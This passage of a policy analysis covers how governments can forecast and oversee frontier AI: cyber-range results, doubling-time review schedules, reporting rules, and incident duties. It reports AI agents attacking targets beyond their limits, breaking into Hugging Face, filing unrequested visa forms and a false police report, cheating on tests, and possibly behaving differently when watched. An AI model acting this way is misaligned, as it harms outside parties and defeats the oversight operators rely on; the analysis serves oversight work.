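These two ranges were small networks without active defenses, so UK AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took a little over five hours. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.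 UK AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable claim about the models' ability, because larger budgets or human help might improve their scores. It doesn't extend to real companies, because the simulated company had no human defenders, UK AISI had turned off some of its protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 succeeded in every completed attempt, so the range shows that GPT-6.2 was faster and cheaper but not how much better it is at getting in.

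### From a doubling time to a review date

An evaluator can use a doubling time to estimate when models will reach a capability threshold:

months until the threshold = doubling time × number of doublings needed

Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and the threshold is 128 minutes. The horizon has to double three times, which takes 24 months at UK AISI's first rate and about 14 months at its second.

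Officials also need time to act on what they find. If they need six months to warn companies and strengthen government networks, the last useful review has to happen at least six months before models reach the threshold.

| Doubling time | Months until the threshold | Latest useful review | Growth in the horizon over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 | Month 18 | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 14.1 | Month 8 | 5.9 times |
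| 4.1 months, the fast end of the range | 12.3 | Month 6 | 7.6 times |

An annual review would work well at the first rate. At the second rate, the review in month 12 would take place only two months before the threshold is reached. The right interval therefore depends on the measured rate, and an interval fixed in government rules will probably be too long if progress speeds up.

An office that plans around an out-of-date doubling time may prepare too late. Using the eight-month figure, it would expect the time horizon to reach the threshold in month 24. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, the horizon by then would be about 34 times its starting length, more than four times the threshold.

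Evaluators could hold one review per doubling. With a doubling time of eight months, the first two reviews would leave 16 and 8 months before the threshold, and both would give officials enough time. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they would leave 9.4 and 4.7 months, so the second would come too late. Hospitals don't replace their old computers any sooner when models improve faster, so an evaluator should first subtract the preparation time and then decide how many reviews to fit into the remaining months.

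It makes sense to plan reviews around the fast end of the range and recalculate after each round of tests, because reviewing too late could mean missing the threshold altogether, while reviewing too early uses some staff time. Evaluators should also test any substantially stronger model when it appears, even if no review is due, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed that a single model can be well ahead of the trend.

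### Where extrapolation fails

UK AISI warns that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". One problem is that AISI has few long tasks. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Once a model does that, evaluators can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR has the same difficulty, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are slow to build and expensive to time, since timing a month-long task means paying several experts for a month each.

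Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts that exploited flaws in the test. Those figures are about four and a half doublings apart, or some 19 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. An evaluator who received only one of them could badly misjudge how soon models would reach a threshold. Developers and testers should therefore report the result under each scoring rule and the number of attempts that involved cheating.

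A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. UK AISI faced this problem in its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026. The tests took place in a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters off. In more than a quarter of the runs, the model attacked targets outside the limits it had been given, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so much less often, and GPT-5.5 never did.

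UK AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. It might have attacked because it thought no real system was at risk, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. Or it might have behaved better than usual because it suspected someone was watching. UK AISI can't rule out either, but it thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

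This test also measured whether a model stays within its instructions, which a time horizon does not measure. Two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in this, and the less obedient one would be more likely to cause a control incident, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits.

### Checking a developer's plan against the tests

The institutes' tests are best for checking developers' claims about what their current models can do. CAISI showed that DeepSeek had overstated how close V4 Pro was to the frontier. The Zero Energy results gave some independent support to OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical for hacking. However, OpenAI's definition concerns real critical systems, and the range was a simulation.

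Tests can only show whether a forecast's date is plausible. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months after the Zero Energy results. If the best agents could already complete one-day software tasks, and the length of task they could complete kept doubling every 4.2 months, they would manage tasks of about 12 working days by then. That would make the goal believable, but agents that can complete 12-day tasks could still have poor judgment about what to study.

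If the trend slowed sharply, an evaluator would have good reason to ask OpenAI why it still expected to meet its date. A continuing trend would show only that the date was still possible.

This kind of testing cannot check many claims about AI research automation. Neither institute could benchmark Claude to find out whether it leads 26% of Anthropic's research, because the answer depends on how Anthropic's staff divide their work. METR needed internal records to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. Testing a current model also cannot show whether its developer will have enough computing capacity for the next one, or will still apply the safeguards it has promised when a rival is about to release something better.

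## Forecasts and plans that regulation requires developers to report

Governments have to find out from a developer how much computing capacity it has booked for next year, or when its staff expect its models to gain the next dangerous ability. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on training plans. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a duty to forecast, and California's SB 53 covers the risks of internal deployment.

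### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing powerful models or intended to. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) the following September. A company would have had to report if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

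- conducting a training run that used more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with fast internal connections (over 300 gigabits a second) and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second for AI training

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over these thresholds, all of them rich technology companies.

A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs never reach a cluster's theoretical peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% of the peak, the run would take about 29 days. A company with a cluster half that size could reach the threshold in about two months, and would then have to report the run but not the cluster.

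Companies would have filed in January, April, July and October, each time listing their plans for the next six months. A run planned well in advance would have appeared in a notice three to six months before it began, but a run started on short notice could have finished before it was reported. If a company had decided on April 20 to start a 29-day run at once, the run would have finished in May, BIS would have learned of it in July, and detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August. Developers usually plan their largest runs further ahead, so this gap was probably small.

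The notice would have been brief, but BIS would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover planned training, protection against theft, ownership of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. BIS could also ask about other "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". An evaluator interested in AI research automation would have had to rely on that clause, because the draft didn't mention the subject.

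BIS could also have checked the answers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about how well American industry can support national defense. The Act also lets officials inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. None of the voluntary American arrangements gives an evaluator comparable powers.

The rule treated all company submissions as confidential, and BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store the data. The concern was sensible, because a single government office holding every frontier developer's training plans and security measures would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

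AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule. The power to require these reports came from the Defense Production Act, not the order, so an administration could propose the requirement again as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

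### Compute as a guide to capability

Compute is about the easiest part of a plan to verify in advance, because a developer has to order chips, sign electricity contracts and find a building months or years before a large training run. An inspector can count the chips, multiply by their speed, and compare the result with the power bill. If a company claimed to plan no large training runs while filling a data center with 100,000 new chips, the inspector would have reason to doubt the claim long before there was a model to test.

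But training compute is a weak guide to a model's ability. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Until then, each new generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations in its first stage of training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

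In that first stage, called pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers then improve the model's behavior and reasoning in post-training. Until late 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could match the performance of a $200 million pre-training run by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods.

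A saving on that scale could bring a training run below a compute threshold. Suppose a model would have needed 5 × 10^26 operations under the old methods, five times the Commerce threshold. With a ninefold saving, it would need about 5.6 × 10^25, and the developer wouldn't have to report the run.

The draft's wording may also have let developers stay under the threshold by counting stages of training separately. It applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations and defined a training run as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and the same again on post-training could argue that these were separate runs, each below the threshold. BIS might well have rejected the argument, but a final rule should have settled it by counting all the compute that goes into a model. SB 53 also sets its threshold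 at 10^26 operations, but includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception because developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute. After that, further progress would again require bigger training runs. If that is right, compute becomes a better guide to capability once developers have used up the gains that require little extra compute. But an evaluator wouldn't know in advance when the next such gain was coming.

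A threshold based on a single training run also leaves out the experiments that come before it, which are more relevant to AI research automation. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. The cluster reports in the Commerce proposal would have given BIS some information about this, since a company runs its experiments on the same machines. But METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from increasing training compute any faster than before. Reports of training compute alone would have shown nothing unusual while the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

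A compute threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter made this complaint when they published the chapter in July 2025. They had assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. But the AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Commerce figure, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest it quickly, or look at measures of capability. An evaluator can reasonably use compute to decide which companies must answer questions, but the questions must be about something other than compute.

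### The forecasting duty in the EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital policy. Meta declined to sign.

The duty to forecast is in Measure 1.1, point 2(c), of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each signatory writes a safety framework and divides each serious risk into tiers, which must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. The signatory then estimates when it will first build a model above "the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models.

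Suppose a developer defines four tiers of hacking ability and its best model is at tier 2. It has to estimate when it will have a model above tier 2. When it builds a tier 3 model, it needs an estimate for tier 4. The developer must always have at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, so that it always has something to forecast. If OpenAI used the two levels of its Preparedness Framework as its tiers for hacking, it would have had to add one above Critical after Astra.

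The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other companies. It must give its reasons, including its assumptions and uncertainties, and make its best efforts to keep gathering relevant evidence after a model is on the market.

This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a stated capability trajectory. The wording refers to when a developer will "have" a model, not when it will release one. A company with a powerful model already on the European market would therefore seem to have to give the AI Office a forecast that includes its unreleased models, which the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover.

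Signatories must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. The Code also lets a developer leave its estimate out of the summary if it can justify the omission. Published estimates are hard to find. The closest is probably Anthropic's warning to investors about its research-speed threshold, which it didn't make under the Code. METR (2025) wrote a template for developers' frameworks that includes a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

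Two further duties concern AI research automation more directly. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory normally gives the AI Office a report that describes how it has used and expects to use the model, including to develop other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to improve the model in the following six months, including any help it expects from other AI models. It must also outline how the company's more advanced models may differ from current ones. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months. An official who read several of these reports in order could notice if a developer was handing more of its research over to AI.

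The forecast might not cover research automation. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions AI research automation only as a possible source of risk, although its description of loss of control includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models". A developer could define its loss-of-control tiers by how well a model evades oversight and carefully forecast when its models will reach them, without saying when it expects AI to do most of its research.

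### What the European Commission can do with a forecast

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but few of those models are still near the frontier.

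These powers apply to breaches of the Act, and a forecast that turns out wrong is not a breach. Under the Code, the AI Office accepts that information about future developments is "subject to change". Even leaving out the estimate wouldn't automatically break the law, since a company can comply in another way. But a signatory that left it out would find it harder to claim that it was following the Code, and the Commission could respond by demanding the company's internal documents.

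The Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a demand for information, which makes a fine a realistic threat. If a developer tells the AI Office that its next tier is three to five years away while its planning documents assume next spring, it couldn't easily explain the difference as honest uncertainty. An evaluator should therefore ask for the forecasts that managers use to buy computing capacity and hire staff, as well as the one written for the regulator.

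It is less clear that the AI Office has enough people to do this. The chairs of the drafting group praised its staff but said they were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. They wrote this a year before enforcement began, so the office may have improved since. The working details were also still under discussion shortly before the deadline. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories and officials met about the safety chapter on July 17.

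### California's summaries of internal use

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* applies after a developer has begun to use a model, whether or not the model is for sale. The law was enacted on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and took effect the following January. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

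Developers must also publish a framework that covers internal deployment. Before using a model extensively inside the company, a developer must explain its risk assessments and safeguards and why it thinks they are adequate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It must also address the risk that the model could get around the company's oversight. These requirements apply even if the developer never releases the model.

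But the law is about catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly committee's analysis describes as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through particular dangers. Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists autonomous cyberattacks and a model's evading the control of its developer or user among these dangers. AI research automation might make several of them more likely, but the law doesn't require a developer to report how much of its research AI is doing, or how fast that share is growing.

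Anthropic's framework under the law, for example, has tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and also covers sabotage by AI and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to describe its plans for complying, in December 2025. Anthropic's separate Risk Reports discuss research speed, but the company adopted that threshold under its own policy, not because California required it.

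The word "summary" also gives developers wide discretion over what to report. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. For example, a summary that followed the public wording of Anthropic's August Risk Report could have been accurate and still omitted how close the company was to its research-speed threshold.

Few people will be able to judge the quality of the summaries. Developers send them to an emergency-management office, and SB 53 gives neither CAISI nor UK AISI a right to see them. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual report on safety incidents, but that report won't cover the summaries of internal use. The law forbids developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could break the law if its summary contradicted its internal assessment, but it would take a whistleblower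 or an investigation to reveal the contradiction.

### What an evaluator would have learned about an automated AI researcher

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good test of all three sets of rules. Suppose the Commerce rule had taken effect, OpenAI followed the EU Code closely, and an American evaluator could read everything each government received.

| Rule | How far ahead it looks | What the evaluator would learn | What OpenAI could leave out |
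|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal | Six months | The dates and size of large training runs and new clusters | What the models are for, unless BIS asked |
| EU Code | No fixed limit for tier estimates; six months for development plans | When OpenAI expects to pass its next risk tiers, and how it uses models to build others | A date for research automation, if no tier measures it |
| California's SB 53 | Not at all; it covers current use | OpenAI's view of catastrophic risks from models its staff already use | How much research AI is doing, and how fast the share is growing |

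Under the Commerce rule, a training run due to start in November 2027 would first have appeared in the July 2027 notice. By then the goal would have been public for well over a year and a half, so the notice would have added little about OpenAI's intentions, but an evaluator could have used it to check them. If OpenAI still claimed to be on schedule but had no suitable run or cluster planned, the evaluator could have asked why.

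The EU reports would probably have been the most useful of the three, mainly because of the section on how a company uses its models to develop others. Every six months or so, they could have shown which parts of its research OpenAI had automated and which it meant to automate next. The tier forecast would have helped only if OpenAI had a tier for research automation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already has a category for self-improvement, so such a tier would have been easy to include.

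The evaluator would have learned the least about the plan from disclosures under SB 53. The summaries might still have contained an important warning, such as an assessment that research agents could disable the monitoring meant to control them. The evaluator would have learned this while OpenAI was using those agents, which is better than learning it from a system card after release, but too late to affect the decision to build them.

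An evaluator with all three kinds of information could compare them and ask about any discrepancies. A developer that forecast no new tier for two years, but had just ordered five times as much computing capacity, would have to explain what the capacity was for. The explanation could be innocent, such as more customers, and the evaluator could check it against the company's sales and its records of research spending.

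### Do forecasting duties invite vague answers?

Developers have reason to give vague forecasts if the rules accept any answer. A developer could tell the AI Office that it expects to reach the next tier in "six months to five years", which is the sort of time range the Code allows. The forecast would almost always be right and would reveal nothing to competitors if it leaked, but officials could hardly plan with it.

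A company may also give a wide estimate for innocent reasons. Researchers often don't know which methods will work, and even UK AISI, whose job is to test these models, was surprised by how quickly they solved its hardest cyber range. A narrow estimate could be less honest than a wide one. Evaluators should object to an estimate that is wider than the company's real uncertainty, but they can't identify one from a single answer.

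Asking for probabilities at fixed dates would help. A developer might give a 10% chance of reaching the tier within six months, 35% within a year and 60% within two years. Although this forecast is very uncertain, officials who need six months to prepare would know there was a 10% chance they were already too late. They could also track changes between versions of the framework. If the one-year figure rose from 35% to 70%, the developer would have to explain the change, because the Code requires it to record how and why it has updated the document.

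Evaluators can then score the forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure in which lower is better:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model reaches the tier by the date and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A company that always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, while one that correctly reports a 10% chance averages 0.09. Over many forecasts, a developer that shares what it knows will therefore do better than one that hedges. With four required risks and 5 to 15 companies, the AI Office would collect 20 to 60 such forecasts a year for each time period, enough to show after a few years which companies' forecasts were reliable.

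Scoring forecasts works only if someone other than the developer decides whether a model has reached a tier. Otherwise a company could protect a bad forecast by delaying the rating or by interpreting its own definition of the tier narrowly. The AI Office could use its powers to check only a random sample of models, plus any model whose developer had forecast a high chance of reaching a tier and then reported that it hadn't.

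How companies define their capability tiers matters as much as the dates they forecast. If a company's next tier is the complete automation of AI research, it can honestly forecast that the tier is years away even while AI is doubling the speed of its work. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, and OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a fivefold one, so two companies on the same path could give very different dates. To get comparable forecasts, a regulator would have to add a common set of tiers, such as speed-ups of 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times, and a common way to measure them.

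The Code lets developers use estimates made with other companies, but it should also require each developer to give its own estimate before seeing anyone else's. A joint estimate could be a good guide to the industry, since averages of many forecasts are often more accurate than individual ones. But it would hide the forecast of a company that knew it was about to pull ahead, which is the forecast an evaluator most wants.

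Punishing wrong forecasts would probably make the problem worse. Companies facing fines for errors would word their estimates as cautiously as the risk section of a securities filing. It makes more sense to penalize a developer for leaving out a probability, giving no reasons, or telling the regulator something different from what it tells its own managers. A company that honestly forecast a 10% chance of reaching the tier, then reached it in three months, would have to explain the forecast to the evaluator but would not be fined.

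## Incidents and discoveries reported before release

Developers' forecasts can't cover incidents they don't expect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI took more than a week to work out that its own agents were responsible. Executive Order 14409 ties government access to a planned release, so officials would not have learned of the break-in through it.

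### Three late discoveries

The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported on August 26 that the test had involved about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

The public therefore knew about the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew it was the source. If a law had required OpenAI to report the problem as soon as it became aware of it, that duty would have begun nine days after the attack started.

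The delays were longer in a case involving Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. Agents gained access in June, and the developer learned of it in August and told the government on September 10. Discovery took between one and three months, and the report took another 10 to 40 days. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. The developer needed better monitoring to shorten the first. An evaluator should therefore ask when the developer discovered an incident and when it reported it.

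Some incidents are hard to notice because they look like ordinary use. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, Anthropic detected these and other incidents, including a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police, in late September, about four months after the May application.

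### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

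NIST's *Computer Security Incident* defines an ordinary cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, or that violates security policy. The system is usually the victim in such an incident, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The emphasis on AI as the source is recent. In May, NIST slides titled *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) still matched the agencies' working definition to cases where AI was the victim or target.

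An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat its action as instructed. They also treat an action as instructed if it results from a harmful behavior that somebody secretly built into the model.

| Event | Ordinary cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
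|---|---|---|
| Agents in a test break into an outside company | Yes | Yes |
| An agent submits visa applications that nobody asked for | Probably not, if it harms no system | Yes, if the action is "significant" |
| An agent steals files after reading an attacker's hidden commands | Yes | No, because the attacker instructed it |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and a filter stops it | Possibly, as a violation of security policy | Probably a near-miss |
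| Researchers ask a model to study encryption and it finds a weakness | No | No |

The exclusion for attackers makes sense, because a company fixes a hijacked agent differently from one that goes beyond its task unprompted. But a developer may need weeks to establish which of the two it has. It should report the incident first and classify it later, because otherwise it could delay the report by continuing to investigate.

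"Significant" is also open to interpretation. Twenty unprocessed visa forms did little damage, but they showed that a test model could contact a government department for months without anyone at Anthropic noticing. An evaluator should judge significance partly by which control failed, since the same failure could have allowed something much worse.

Near-misses are useful for the same reason, but their number is hard to interpret. A company that reports forty in a quarter may have agents that misbehave more often than those of a company that reports two, or it may just have better monitoring. To compare the two counts, an evaluator would need to know how much of its agents' activity each company monitors.

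The agencies also tell companies to keep the evidence: model weights, unfinished versions of the model, activity logs, and actions a filter rejected. After fixing a problem, a company should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's steps. A government team could use the same records to repeat that check months later. Companies should notify victims and meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily share details with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

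### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House already had general safety promises from some of these companies. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The commitments are voluntary, though President Trump calls them "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026).

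Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that part of their job is to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and to recommend a better response, including under existing government powers.

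The Force adopted its charter on October 15. As Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports, it agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

AI research automation isn't on the list by name. It could fit under the third area, but only if the advisers ask how much control people keep over research that AI does.

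The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations. According to Stan, that period began when the Force adopted the charter, which makes the deadline February 12, 2027. If it began with Trump's announcement, the deadline would be February 1.

It is unclear whether developers must report incidents. After the visa case, the Force told companies that they had to notify the government and repair the damage, but UA.News reports that the account of this demand mentioned no penalty or way to monitor compliance. Participants in the October 15 meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan. Two days later, Clayton said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. For now, officials are demanding reports without naming a law that requires them. Developers may comply anyway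 because they saw the Commerce Department force two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

There is a good case for making the duty to report incidents explicit. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that reports an incident gets bad headlines and looks less safe than one that stays quiet. However, companies may look less hard for incidents if each one brings trouble. Clayton has told developers that they are responsible if their products hack a website, which is fair to the victims but gives companies another reason not to find out whether this has happened. A reporting law could reduce this problem by punishing late or false reports heavily and treating prompt ones leniently.

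Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is responsible for the Force's reporting system. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a separate group on the Accord. The Accord's audits would be a natural place to check whether a company had reported its incidents on time, but they would cover only the six signatories. They would miss an incident at any other company, such as a startup whose agents broke into a hospital.

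### The encryption discoveries of December 2026

On December 2, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. This was not a control incident, because no agent had disobeyed instructions.

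The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organizations can't fix them with an ordinary software patch. They have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say these methods don't share the weaknesses. Neither the government nor the two developers named the affected methods. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that received a briefing, told one person to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. If he is right, the weaknesses affect a large share of the world's encrypted data.

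Outsiders can't check the discovery, but a second government has vouched for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid. The NSA had briefed his agency.

Officials were less clear about the danger. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In its own announcement, the NSA referred to a "significant threat". Reuters couldn't reconcile the two, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026).

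Both could be true. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Cryptographers judge this danger with a simple inequality. Information is at risk if:

years it must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until an attack works

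Suppose an attack will work in eight years and an agency needs three years to change its systems. The names of its informants must stay secret for at least ten years. Together, those periods total at least thirteen years, which is more than eight, so the agency is already late. A payment that only has to stay private for a month is safe. The threat is therefore significant for the agency, but not immediate or widespread.

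The two developers' plans suggest that they take the danger seriously. They have moved their switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

The vague announcement also caused confusion. Otto connected the NSA's advisory with a different Anthropic result, published on November 30, which slightly weakened the case for two of the post-quantum standards. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but the companies have since said the two findings are unrelated. A reader who made the same connection might have concluded that the flaw was in the post-quantum standards rather than the cryptography they replace, and delayed switching.

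### Would a planned test have found them?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do, so in one sense the results came from planned tests. But the developers ran those tests themselves, and the government learned the results because the developers passed them on.

An ordinary government benchmark would probably have missed the weaknesses. Benchmark writers normally need to know the right answer to each task, or at least that there is one, so they can't write a task around a weakness nobody knows about. The NSA's classified benchmark may include something more open-ended, but outsiders can't tell.

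Evaluators could avoid this problem by asking a model to break versions of real encryption with much shorter keys, then comparing the amount of computation it uses with what the best published attack needs. If the model needs only a tenth as much, it has probably found a new method. Evaluators can easily check a recovered key by using it to decrypt the message.

A short test could still miss the discovery by chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a weakness on each serious attempt. An evaluator who runs ten attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success (1 − 0.99^10), while a developer that runs 500 over several months has a more than 99% chance. The evaluator could honestly report that the model had failed every attempt, and weeks later the developer could tell the government that the same model had succeeded.

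A public warning sign appeared in October, when The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that more than 300 mathematical results from an internal OpenAI model had worried some leading cryptographers. An evaluator following OpenAI's statements could have added cryptography to its tests at that point, although the companies may already have made their discoveries.

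### What a duty to report discoveries should cover

Restricting a dangerous model doesn't contain a discovery made with it, because anyone who learns the method may be able to use it without the model. A reporting duty should therefore apply to the finding, whether or not the developer plans to release the model. It could require a developer to report credible evidence, produced by a model or with its help, that a widely used protection is much weaker than its users assume. The clearest example would be a serious weakness in a common form of encryption. Another would be a reliable way to get a dangerous order past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen customers.

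The reporting duty needs a threshold, and for encryption the natural measure is how much computation an attack takes. Suppose the best known attack takes 2^128 steps and a model finds one that takes 2^100. At 10^20 steps a second, the cluster speed in the Commerce Department's old proposal, the time needed would drop from about 100 billion years to about 400. The attack would still be impractical, but the margin of safety would have shrunk by a factor of 268 million, and the next improvement might make an attack practical. A report required only at that point would come too late, so the duty should cover any large reduction in the computation needed.

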